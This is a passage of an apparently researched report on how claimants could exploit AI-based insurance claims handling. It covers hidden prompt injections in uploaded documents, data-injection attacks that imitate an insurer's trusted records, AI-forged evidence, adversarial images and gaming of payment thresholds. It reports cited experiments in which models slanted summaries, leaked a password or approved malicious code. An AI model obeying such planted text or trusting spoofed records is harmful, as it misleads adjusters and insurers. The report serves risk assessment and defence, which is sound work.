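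The insurance prototype of Lieberthal and colleagues has the same gap, because the model can meet the requirement to cite evidence by citing a hidden sentence. The requirement could still help an adjuster who looks up the citation and finds nothing visible there on the page. Lieberthal and colleagues leave adversarial testing to future research.

### Changing the decision, the summary or the action

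A claimant would use a hidden passage differently depending on who decides the claim. If software decides, the claimant can try to change the decision directly, as the homeowner did by changing the cause of the leak. If an adjuster decides, the better target is the summary the adjuster reads, which could be made to leave out the months of dripping or describe the documents as complete and consistent.

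Lian and colleagues tested both kinds of interference, among others, in seven chat services. They uploaded Word files that each contained one instruction in the middle of ordinary text, then asked for a summary. The four instructions were to refuse the task, output an unrelated sentence, send the reader to a website, or describe the document as nearly worthless. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed two, Perplexity followed one, and ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet 4 followed none.

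The instruction to slant the summary worked on five of the seven services, more than any other instruction. It is also the hardest to notice. An adjuster who gets a refusal or a sentence about the weather knows that something has gone wrong, but a slanted summary looks like any other. The test shows which services could fail but not how often, and Kimi gave different answers to identical requests.

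People have already put hidden instructions in documents meant for real readers. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes a business report about bank deposits that had instructions in transparent text on its cover and page 9, directing AI programs how to present the report's publisher in a summary. According to Turrin, the publisher was as surprised as anyone. A homeowner could likewise upload a plumber's PDF without knowing that it contains hidden instructions.

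The third possible target is an action, such as sending a payment, changing the bank details on a file or closing an investigation. The attack works only if the agent can take that action. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. An action can also give away information. Lian and colleagues got Grok 3 to put a password from earlier in a conversation into a web link. A similar attack on a claims agent with access to other people's medical records could do more harm.

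### False data that pose as the insurer's own

A related attack needs no instruction at all. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, a study led from Seoul National University with a co-author at the University of Illinois, divide what an agent reads into three parts. In insurance terms, *I* stands for the insurer's orders. *T* stands for trusted data that the insurer's own software produced, such as the date on which a file arrived or the result of a policy lookup. *U* stands for untrusted data that outsiders wrote, such as the plumber's report. The attacker's text, *A*, always arrives inside *U*. If *M* is the model's output, ordinary prompt injection succeeds when

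M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

so the model responds as if the attacker's text were part of its orders. Agent data injection succeeds when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

and the model responds as if the insurer's own software had produced the attacker's text. The agent goes on doing the job that the insurer gave it, but with false records.

Software passes records to an agent in a fixed format, with brackets, quotation marks or tags around each field. In this attack, the attacker imitates that format inside a field that outsiders control, so that part of the field looks like a separate record. A conventional program would reject an imperfect imitation or treat it as plain text, but a language model often reads it as a real record. In one demonstration, the body of an email contained what looked like a second email from a different person, and the agent named that person as the sender.

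Another demonstration, closer to the work of a claims department, involved AI agents that programmers use to review code changes proposed by outsiders. Choi and colleagues wrote a description of a change that imitated the record of a completed review step and contained harmless code. The agent assumed the step was done, judged the change safe and moved to accept the real code, which was malicious. The three agents in this test (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) all asked the user for approval first. But the explanation they showed the user was based on the false record, so approval alone could not have stopped the attack.

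A repairer's report might similarly imitate the result of a coverage check, or a note that an inspector has visited the kitchen. This differs from fabricated evidence such as a forged invoice, which the model treats as an outside document and could compare with other information. If the model mistakes part of a report for the insurer's own inspection record, nothing prompts it to check.

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on single questions about structured records. When the records were in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, the attack succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases. They then built an agent on GPT-5.2 and gave it tasks in simulated email, chat, banking and travel systems. In these tests, 49.1% of 108 data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary instruction attacks.

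That contrast probably overstates the difference between the two methods. The 935 instruction attacks came from a benchmark published in 2024, so developers had time to train models against similar attacks, while the 108 data attacks were new. The researchers also assume that the attacker knows the format of the agent's records. A homeowner with one claim usually wouldn't, but a repair shop that uses the insurer's claims system every day could learn it more easily, as could anyone able to make repeated attempts. Imitations that did not form a complete record succeeded less often, in 11.8–20.0% of cases.

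### How often hidden instructions work

No published experiment appears to have tested hidden instructions on a working claims system. The best-studied comparison is the review of scientific papers, where authors, like claimants, supply the document and gain from a favourable assessment. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction to be positive. They altered the font so that a person saw a harmless line where software extracted the instruction.

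Among papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, the researchers counted how many scored higher with the instruction and how many reached 8, which would usually mean acceptance. The ranges cover three sets of conference papers.

| Model | Released | Score rose (%) | Score reached 8 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 25.8–96.4 | 25.8–94.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 10.2–20.2 | 7.0–8.1 |
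| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | October 2025 | 8.8–13.3 | 0.0–7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7.3–13.0 | 0.3–4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 35.7–78.4 | 25.0–68.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 73.6–78.6 | 63.3–71.3 |

OpenAI's models became much more resistant over two years, but the newest model in the test was among the easiest to manipulate. An insurer therefore can't judge the risk from a model's release date. The comparison is a little unfair to the Gemini and Qwen models, which gave most papers high scores from the start. That left fewer papers to test them on, and those papers were perhaps already closer to a score of 8. GPT-5.4 gave at least 88% of the papers in each set a score below 8, so many of its papers needed a larger increase to reach it.

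The instruction also seemed to soften the written criticism. With Claude-Haiku-4.5, 39% of the reviews contained fewer negative points than before, though few scores changed. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper, because the measure counts reviews that lost criticisms without subtracting those that gained some.

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers suggests that the content of the instruction matters more than its position or repetition. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. A general instruction to be positive raised the average score from 6.86 to 7.21. Neither repeating it up to nine times in a paper nor moving it made much difference. When the instruction was on the first page, 62.7% of papers scored 8, compared with 59.2% when it was in the middle. However,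 Li and colleagues found that position had a large effect with Gemini-3-Flash, where an instruction at the end of the paper raised 91% of the low scores.

Instructions that named a particular result had a much larger effect. When Zhu and colleagues hid an instruction in papers to give a perfect 10, GPT-5-mini gave that score to 30% of them, though it had never done so otherwise. An instruction to list only one weakness also worked in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o-mini followed the first instruction in 57% of cases and the second in 81%. Claims software also produces particular results that an instruction could name, including the cause of loss, the amount and the decision on whether the claim is covered. Anyone who has received a settlement letter can guess most of them.

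Peer review is a poor guide to claims in another respect. A review score is an opinion, and no document settles whether a paper deserves a 6 or an 8. Whether a pipe leaked suddenly is a question of fact, and the rest of the claim file may contradict a false answer. Evidence from business documents nevertheless suggests that models are no harder to sway about facts than about opinions.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on six tasks in which software turns one industrial document into another. One task is to extract facts from suppliers' bids, and another is to classify hazards from a supplier's safety data sheet. Suppliers, like claimants, provide the documents and gain from how the buyer reads them. The researchers inserted five kinds of instructions: to override the task, leave out information, replace a true fact with a false one, break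 the required format, or leak something.

Over 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. That average includes trials in which the researchers added the instruction to the end of the request itself, which a claimant can't do. When the instruction was inside the document, 57.0% succeeded. Results also varied widely by model. Three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, followed 83.8% to 89.7% of the instructions, GPT-4o followed 55.8%, and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives two different version numbers) followed 10.7%. Small open models can run on a company's own computers, which may appeal to an insurer that doesn't want to send medical records elsewhere.

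Claude Sonnet's average was low, but it followed 45% of the instructions to replace a true fact with a false one, a weakness that matters for claims. GPT-4o followed all of them. Sonnet followed none of the instructions to override the task, and 5% or fewer of those to leave something out, break the format or leak information. Watson and colleagues suggest that an instruction to replace a fact resembles an ordinary request for a correction. Claim files contain many real corrections, such as a revised estimate or a new date of loss, so a claims agent that rejected them all would be useless.

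These figures might be somewhat too high. The researchers measured success by searching the output for telltale words, so a model that quoted the false value to warn about it could count as a failure. They also used invented documents in plain text, so the trials skipped the step in which software extracts hidden text from a PDF. On the other hand, *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which reports 143,745 queries and covers 37 applications, found that real applications were more vulnerable than the versions researchers usually test.

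A claims department differs from these settings in ways that could help or hurt it. A claim file usually holds documents from several people, so a hidden instruction in one has to outweigh the rest. Fixed rules may also cap the payment regardless of the model's output. But while a conference paper gets several reviewers, the software may process a $250 claim for spoiled food only once, and a successful instruction in that claim produces a cash payment within hours.

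### What resistance is worth to an insurer

The lowest attack success rates measured on recent models can make hidden passages unprofitable for claimants. Suppose the homeowner with the excluded leak would gain $1,750 from a successful hidden passage, the insurer finds such passages 5% of the time, and getting caught costs the homeowner $500. The expected penalty is $25 and adding a passage costs almost nothing, so the attempt is profitable if it succeeds more than about 1.4% of the time. Choi and colleagues measured a 0.2% success rate for instruction attacks on GPT-5.2, which gives an expected gain of $3.50 before the penalty. Watson and colleagues measured a 45% success rate for false corrections on Claude Sonnet, which raises the expected gain to about $790.

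The 0.2% could also be a misleading forecast. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers still test defences mainly against instructions written by people, although 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey used automated search to find wording that works on a particular model. A model that resists every known phrase can still fail against a new one. Most claimants wouldn't run such a search, but a fraud ring could, and it could then reuse the result in many claims.

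The strongest models on sale at the end of 2026 are newer than any in these experiments. They may well do better against plain commands, since OpenAI's models improved so much between 2024 and 2026. Their performance against false corrections and imitation records is harder to predict, because a model can resist these only by judging whether a statement is true or where it came from. An insurer that wants to know its exposure would have to test its model inside its own software, with its own kinds of documents and with false facts as well as commands.

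### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best measurement of how often people try to instruct an AI through a document comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text. Their software flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%, and manual checks suggest that roughly 86% of the flags were correct.

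In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text listed skills, job requirements or credentials, presumably to match an employer's keywords, and contained no instructions. Some of these CVs date from 2019, before employers commonly used language models. The shares that Zhang and colleagues report imply that about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained explicit instructions. In the larger of their two collections, the rate of hidden text of all kinds rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, possibly because applicants had become more wary of getting caught. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether hidden text helped applicants get jobs.

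It is hard to say whether claimants would do this more or less often than job applicants. A job applicant who gets caught loses one application, while a claimant may face prosecution. But a claimant can gain money directly, and the advantage would not wear off as others copied it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that hidden text moved a candidate up the ranking when few candidates used it, but the benefit approached zero once about 80% did, because they were competing for the same few places. Claimants don't compete with each other in this way, so an insurer that wrongly pays for one excluded leak can wrongly pay for the next one too.

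Courts have dealt with at least two cases, which are relevant to insurance because litigants and lawyers also write to insurers. In May 2026 a labour court in Brazil sanctioned two lawyers who had put white text on a white background in a petition, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. In August, Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) reported a similar attempt in the United States. The plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, who had no lawyer, had hidden instructions for any AI system that might read the filing. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that the judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and barred the plaintiff from filing electronically. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) notes that the court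 does not use AI, so the instructions could not have influenced it. The plaintiff evidently thought the attempt worthwhile without knowing whether any software would read the filing.

No documented attack of this kind on an insurer appears to be public. The loss figures that circulate online come without an insurer's name, a date or a court record, so they are not evidence of one. The lack of cases partly reflects how few insurers yet let a language model decide or pay claims, but it is weak evidence that nobody has tried. When an attack succeeds, the claim is paid and nobody complains. An insurer that doesn't compare the extracted text with the visible page has no way to notice. Insurers that detect an attack can refuse the claim and have little reason to publicize the weakness. The same attack in a court filing is more likely to be exposed, because the opposing party has good reason to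 examine the filing and tell the judge.

The lack of public reports is evidence against widespread attempts that insurers often detect, but hardly any evidence against occasional attempts, or against frequent ones that insurers miss. As a hypothetical example, if 100 claimants a year submitted documents with instructions to the claims agent, insurers noticed a tenth of the attempts, and one in 20 of those became public, the expected number of public cases would be 0.5 a year. The probability of a year with none would be about 61%. With 2,000 attempts a year and the same rates, the expected number would be ten, and a year with none would be very unlikely.

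## Fabricated and altered evidence

Hidden instructions have not yet appeared in a public insurance case, but insurers regularly catch forged invoices and doctored photographs. The false content in this evidence is visible and looks like what an honest claimant would send. Forgery is much older than claims software, but AI tools have made it faster.

### What claimants fabricate

Many forgeries start from a real photograph. In *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, Rosanes describes a case that The Times first reported. Someone copied a picture of a van from its owner's company page on social media, used AI to add a crack to the bumper, and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened. An adjuster who looked up the van would have found a real vehicle and owner. Allianz, which disclosed the case, said that criminals support altered pictures with invented repair invoices.

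Editing can also remove details from a picture. *Can you spot the fake claim?*, published by SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, shows a genuine picture of a yellow car after AI was used to break the windscreen, change the number plates and erase the bystanders. An investigator might have used those bystanders to work out when and where the picture was taken.

Some claimants fake evidence without AI. *‘Amateurish’ AI images a feature of exaggerated claims*, in Insurance News, describes recent cases at the British insurer Admiral in which claimants used pictures of damaged luggage from the internet and changed a car's number plate to claim twice. Admiral calls many of the doctored images it sees amateurish, but says AI is making them more realistic. The insurer may see mainly amateurish images because it fails to detect the more convincing ones.

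Receipts and invoices are easier to fake than photographs because they need only a letterhead, some plausible items and a total. Jon Bethell of the insurance broker Verlingue told Insurance Times that fake receipts would get past claims teams that handle thousands of claims a week. He said insurers always send someone to inspect a high-value loss but can't afford to do so for every £2,000 claim.

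Medical records used to be harder to fake, because a forger had to know clinical terms and billing codes. Recamara (2026) points out in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* that a language model supplies both and can document a procedure that never took place.

False identities let one person appear as several claimants. The Association of British Insurers' (ABI) *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* describes a man who collected nearly £12,000 through fake home insurance claims under several identities. A court sentenced him to 20 months in prison for his second set of similar offences in eight years. The ABI doesn't mention AI in this case, but AI could make the method easier. People now commonly prove who they are with a photograph of a passport, and *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a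 note from the law firm Debevoise, warns that models such as Google's Gemini 3 can fabricate the kinds of images that businesses rely on.

### Cost, volume and consistency

Cheaper forgery makes small frauds worthwhile and also removes a practical limit on how many false claims a fraud ring can file. A ring that submits the same photograph of a dented door to five insurers risks discovery if two of them compare files. If it can generate a different dent for each claim at almost no cost, the insurers will find no duplicate photographs.

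Language models may also make forged claims more consistent. The kitchen claim has nine pieces of evidence (the homeowner's description, the plumber's report, the invoice and six photographs), which makes 36 pairs that could contradict each other. The invoice might give a date before the leak, or a photograph might show tiles where the report mentions wood. Suppose a person forging the file by hand has a 3% chance of a slip in each pair, independently of the others. The chance of at least one contradiction is then 67%. If a language model writes all the documents from the same set of facts and this cuts the chance of a slip to 0.3%, the chance of at least one contradiction falls to 10%.

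These percentages are invented, but they show why consistency within a claim file is weaker evidence that the claim is genuine than it used to be. Photographs are still harder to keep consistent, because a generated kitchen may change slightly from one picture to the next, but a forger can avoid this by editing six real photographs of the same kitchen. Even a consistent file may still conflict with records that the forger doesn't control, such as the plumber's business registration or the history of the bank account.

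Doubt about digital evidence can also hurt insurers. Matt Gilham, a fraud consultant, told Insurance Times that claimants have begun to challenge insurers' own digital evidence as AI-made. Insurers rely on such evidence in some of their largest cases. Allianz UK (2026) describes a cyclist who claimed £10 million after a fairly modest collision and said the injuries required round-the-clock care. Surveillance showed the cyclist regularly leaving home without apparent symptoms. A claimant in that position could now argue that the surveillance evidence was AI-made.

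### What insurers have counted

Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* reports the ABI's figures for 2025, released in October 2026. Insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion, an average of £14,300 each. Exaggerated losses were the most common kind, with 26,900 cases, or 29% of the total. The figures don't separate claims that used AI-generated evidence. They also omit the total number of claims received, so they can't show what share was fraudulent.

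The number of detected cases fell by 2.7%, while their value rose by 14%. The number should have risen if AI had led to many more small false claims and insurers were catching a steady share of them. Hughes (2026) gives the ABI's interpretation in the headline, *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*. Higher repair costs, or insurers concentrating their checks on large claims, would produce the same pattern. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain because the ABI seems to have revised its 2024 figures. It originally reported 98,400 cases worth £1.16 billion, but the new percentages imply about 96,500 cases worth £1.18 billion.

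Travel insurance is the only type of cover where the figures resemble what easier forgery would cause. Detected cases rose by 85% to 4,500 but their total value rose by only 16%, so the average value fell by more than a third, to about £1,900. But travel accounts for under 1% of the value of detected fraud, and the ABI doesn't say how these claimants supported their claims. Better detection of small fraudulent travel claims could explain the change just as well.

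Commenting on the ABI figures, the head of the City of London Police's insurance fraud unit says that insurers detect more than 250 fraudulent claims a day and that this is probably "just the tip of the iceberg." The daily figure is the ABI's 93,900 divided by 365, not a separate count.

Individual insurers also publish totals, but these cover different things. Aviva (2026) reports suspect claims, a looser category than proven fraud. Its total also includes the Direct Line brands for the first time, which accounts for part of the "record". Allianz UK's count covers fraud by people selling fake policies as well as false claims. Zurich's figure, in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026), covers casualty, motor and property claims, and Admiral's, in *The White Lie Effect* (Admiral Group, 2026), covers motor, home and travel.

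| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Cases | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI | 2025 | Detected fraudulent claims at British general insurers | 93,900 | £1.34bn | £14,300 |
| Aviva | 2025 | Suspect claims, including Direct Line | 18,400+ | £233m | about £12,700 |
| Allianz UK | 2025 | Fraud cases of all kinds | 34,200+ | £173.9m saved | about £5,100 |
| Zurich | 12 months to about November 2026 | Fraudulent casualty, motor and property claims | 4,359 | £109.3m | about £25,100 |
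| Admiral | 2025 | Detected fraudulent motor, home and travel claims | not stated | £86.8m | not stated |

These rows overlap and use different definitions, so they shouldn't be added up or used to rank the insurers. Every total also mixes AI-made evidence with staged crashes, invented injuries and ordinary exaggeration. Allianz UK doesn't mention AI in its list of the biggest trends of 2025, which includes an 84% rise in staged accidents, a 61% rise in crashes that fraudsters deliberately caused with innocent drivers, and claimants adding fake injuries after the insurer has accepted a modest claim. One such claim grew from £8,000 to £56,000.

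Some secondary reports attribute entire fraud figures to AI. Aviva says that fraudsters increasingly use AI-generated images and documents, but OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes AI tools as "leading to" more than £230 million of fraudulent claims. Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026) gives doctored images as the cause of a rise in fraudulent claims at Admiral, from £50.9 million in 2024 to £86.8 million in 2025. Admiral says that such images contributed, but it links the increase to exaggerated claims and improved detection. Improved detection alone could account for the whole increase. An insurer that used to catch 30% of its fraud and now catches 51% will report about 70% more, even if claimants cheat as much as before.

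### Impressions and surveys

Without counts, much of the public discussion relies on what people in the industry believe. Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026) reports that executives at a Las Vegas conference warned that AI-generated claims are outpacing defences. They may be right, since they see files that outsiders don't, but Gilham, who also works with these cases, says the true frequency of fraudulent evidence is "still not consistently quantified."

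The most detailed survey comes from Verisk, a data company that sells fraud-detection tools to insurers. Verisk surveyed 1,000 American consumers and 300 insurance claims professionals, according to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026). Of the consumers, 36% said they would consider digitally altering a claim photograph or document. Among Generation Z, 55% were at least somewhat likely to make a "small, rule-bending edit", compared with 12% of baby boomers.

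These answers measure willingness in an imagined situation, and some respondents might only want to make a genuine loss clearer. Far fewer people admit to having exaggerated a claim, with or without AI. Admiral puts the figure at one in eight, though people probably underreport this.

In the Verisk survey, 98% of insurers agreed that AI-powered editing tools are fuelling a rise in digital fraud. This figure measures opinion and does not show how many claims contain doctored images. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* cites a survey with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which only 7% of anti-fraud professionals, and none of those working in insurance, called their organisation more than moderately prepared for AI-assisted fraud.

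### Australia's joint platform

The Insurance Council of Australia's *ICA, EXL and Shift launch new collaboration* (2025) announced a national platform on which insurers will share fraud patterns and run joint investigations, starting with car insurance. The council's 49 members make up about 85% of the country's general insurance industry. Two technology companies, Shift and EXL, were due to start building the platform in early 2026.

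The announcement concerns organised networks and doesn't mention generated images or documents. Andrew Gill, who runs the industry's counter-fraud body, explains why in Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls*, describing the country's organised insurance criminals as "very organised but not particularly sophisticated". They use the same vehicles, damage photographs and fake injuries in claims to several insurers and count on the companies not talking to each other. Insurers can easily catch this by sharing data.

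Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that by October 2026 insurers believed their defences had not kept up with doctored photographs and invented paperwork. If fraud rings start to generate a new photograph for each claim, the platform will no longer be able to link those claims by matching reused photographs, one of its easiest checks. It could still link them through a vehicle, telephone number or bank account, which are harder for a ring to replace than a picture.

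### Health claims

The largest case with a documented role for AI is in American health insurance. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against 324 people over schemes with $14.6 billion in intended losses. According to Recamara, prosecutors allege that two executives of Pakistani marketing companies used AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. The executives allegedly sold the recordings with stolen patient data, which supported about $703 million in fraudulent claims.

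That sum is the value of the claims in the alleged scheme, and the recordings were only one part of it. The stolen data were probably at least as important, since a claim needs a real patient's details before anyone asks for proof of consent. The recordings show that AI can be used to fake evidence other than pictures of damage. An insurer that asks for proof of consent expects a recorded voice, and a model can now generate one for every name on a stolen list.

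Other evidence from health insurance is weaker. An executive at the American health insurer Highmark told Recamara that the company is "starting to see" AI used against it. Pindrop, which sells software that identifies callers by voice, says some customers received 15,000 automated calls in a couple of months. These were calls rather than claims, and Recamara doesn't report how many led to a payment.

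### Can people and models tell the difference?

SAS, which sells detection software, has published a quiz in which two of three crash photographs are fake. The quiz shows that convincing fakes exist, but SAS chose the pictures, so it can't show how often people miss fakes. Controlled tests have mostly used faces, general scenes and medical images, so results for damaged bumpers and receipts have to be inferred from those.

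In the largest of these studies, published by Microsoft researchers in 2025, more than 12,500 people played an online game in which they made about 287,000 judgements on whether a picture was real or AI-generated. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They did worse on landscapes than on portraits, which matters to insurers because claim photographs usually show a street, a car or a room. People also struggle with faces. Nightingale and Farid reported in 2022 that people scored 48% when trying to tell real faces from synthetic ones, and that another group scored 59% after some training. An adjuster who compares a claimant with a passport photograph may therefore be unable to tell whether the face in the photograph is synthetic.

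Medical images are closer to insurance claims, and the people who read them are experts. Tordjman and colleagues, in a study published in *Radiology* in 2026, showed 17 radiologists X-rays, some made with ChatGPT. Before the radiologists knew the purpose of the study, only 41% of them noticed that something was artificial. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average. Four language models that could read images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 57% and 85% on the same task.

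The difference between the two conditions matters more for claims than the 75%. A medical reviewer at an insurer normally looks at an X-ray to see whether the bone is broken, and has little reason to ask whether the image is real. The scores also date quickly, since the models that make images and those that examine them have both improved since the test.

Altered real scans may be even harder to notice than generated ones. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues used a neural network to add signs of lung cancer to some real CT scans and remove them from others, and listed insurance fraud among the possible motives. Three radiologists who didn't know about the manipulation diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. Even after they were told, the added tumours misled them 60% of the time and the removals 87%. The exact percentages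 are uncertain because only three radiologists took part.

A viewer has even fewer clues that a receipt is fake. A forger can get the structure of a face or a chest wrong, but a receipt is a few lines of print, and few adjusters know what a particular shop's receipts should look like. Insurers can use forensic tools and records of where a file came from, but Gilham notes that the way they collect and handle uploads can strip out metadata, the information stored with a file about how and when a device made it.

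### Images that mislead only the classifier

A different kind of altered image looks the same to a person before and after the change, but makes an image classifier give another answer. Researchers call these adversarial examples. The attacker adds a small change δ to an image *x*, with no part of the image altered by more than a tiny amount ε:

x′ = x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

A simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each colour value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. A small photograph has about 150,000 colour values. A change of 0.004 in each, on a scale from 0 to 1, is too small to see, but if the average |wᵢ| is 0.001, it raises the score by 0.6, which could easily carry it over a threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this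 explanation in 2014. Modern classifiers are more complicated, but often behave in roughly this way for very small changes.

Finlayson and colleagues connected the idea to medical billing in *Science* in 2019. They showed two apparently identical pictures of a harmless mole, one that a classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Their argument was mainly about incentives. If an insurer pays for surgery only when an algorithm confirms the diagnosis, a clinic gains from an image that produces the confirmation. They saw this as a continuation of existing practice, because clinics already choose billing codes with payment in mind, and different codes for the same patient can turn a refusal into an approval.

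The warning was based on earlier experiments with classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. When Finlayson and colleagues had full access to the software, they could make it misclassify images almost every time. Kurakin and colleagues also showed in 2016 that some altered images still misled a classifier after being printed and photographed.

Later work found real attackers using simpler methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) examined fraudulent web pages that had got past a commercial detector based on machine learning. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping or blurring a company's logo, which need no mathematics and no access to the detector. There also appears to be no public, confirmed case of an insurer paying a claim because of an adversarial image.

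Claimants have good reasons to prefer ordinary forgery. An adversarial photograph of an undamaged bumper still shows an undamaged bumper, so it fails as soon as a person looks at it, whereas the crack that someone added to the van could pass both human and automated review. The invisible change also has to be designed for the insurer's classifier, which a claimant normally can't examine, and it may stop working when the insurer replaces that classifier. The clinic that Finlayson and colleagues had in mind is better placed than most claimants because it submits many images and sees which ones the insurer accepts. Its method would make most sense where software approves treatment without human review, or where the image is ambiguous enough that a doctor would defer to the software.

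## Learning the decision rule and adapting claims to it

A claimant who knows how the insurer decides can often get a better result without forging or hiding anything. For example, a clinic that knows which diagnoses raise its payment can make sure its doctors record them. Only some claims adapted this way contain a lie, and a search for hidden text or altered images will find nothing wrong with any of them.

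### When claimants know the rule

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their data to get a favourable result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. The paper's opening example is a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books to choose its pupils. Parents can respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads, and the number of books then no longer predicts which children will do well.

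In insurance terms, the insurer first commits to a rule *f*, which gives a result f(x) for a claim with features *x*. The claimant knows the rule and can submit *x′* instead of *x*, at a cost c(x, x′). The best choice for the claimant is the *x′* that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Hardt and colleagues use a rule *f* with two results, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2 to the claimant. A claimant alters the file only if the true version would be rejected and a change costing less than 2 would get it accepted, and then makes the cheapest such change. The insurer wants to sort claims by their original features, so it has to choose *f* with these changes in mind.

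Suppose software scores the evidence for a sudden leak from 0 to 100, and a claim deserves payment if its true score is at least 60. Claimants can add up to 15 points by choosing better words and photographs, but adding more would take more effort than the payment is worth. If the insurer sets the pass mark at 60, everyone with a true score of 45 or more can get paid. If it sets the pass mark at 75, only those with a true score of at least 60 can reach it, so the decisions are correct. This works only if all claimants adapt their files equally well. An honest homeowner with a true score of 65 who simply describes the leak gets nothing.

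The insurer also has to know how much claimants can raise their scores. If a writing tool lets them add 30 points instead of 15, a pass mark of 75 again lets in everyone who would score 45 or more without it.

The best rule is easy to find with one score and one pass mark, but may not be with many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a change is the price of what the claimant ends up with minus the value of what they had. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can also be hard to find a locally optimal rule, one that no small adjustment would improve. These results concern worst cases. A more practical limitation is that claimants in the original model bear a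 cost for changing their data but never face an investigation. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) addresses this by adding audit risk.

### Claims that gather under a limit

A limit on straight-through payment is a simple rule of this kind. Suppose an insurer pays claims of up to $500 without human review and sends larger ones to an adjuster, who always establishes the true loss. A thousand claimants have true losses spread evenly between $0 and $500. If the cost of padding rises as in the falsification model, and padding a claim by $100 costs the claimant $50, everyone pads by $100 unless that would take the claim over $500.

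A claimant with a loss of $250 claims $350. A claimant with a loss of $450 claims $500, because a claim for $550 would go to an adjuster. Everyone with a loss between $400 and $500 does the same, so 200 of the 1,000 claims are for exactly $500. In practice, these claims would be spread a little below $500, since some people would avoid the round number.

Most of the padding is outside the easily visible cluster of claims at the $500 limit. The 200 claimants at the limit pad by $50 on average, or $10,000 in total. The other 800 pad by $100 each, or $80,000 in total. An insurer that investigated only the claims at $500 would find a ninth of the padding.

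Some honest claimants would also be in the cluster. A homeowner with a $520 loss might leave out a $20 item to avoid waiting a week for an adjuster. If people would give up as much as $40 for fast payment, and losses just above $500 are as common as those just below, another 80 claims end up at $500. These claimants receive less than the insurer owes them. The cluster shows that people know the limit, but the insurer can't tell from it which of them exaggerated.

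### Working out an unpublished rule

Insurers can keep their limits secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often learn them from the decisions. A repair shop that gets some invoices paid within minutes and others after several days knows that the limit lies between the largest fast payment and the smallest slow one. If its ordinary invoices are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, the shop can locate the limit to within roughly $10 after about 200 of them, without making any false statements. A shop that chooses the amounts deliberately can halve the remaining range with each invoice, so seven invoices narrow a $1,000 range to less than $8.

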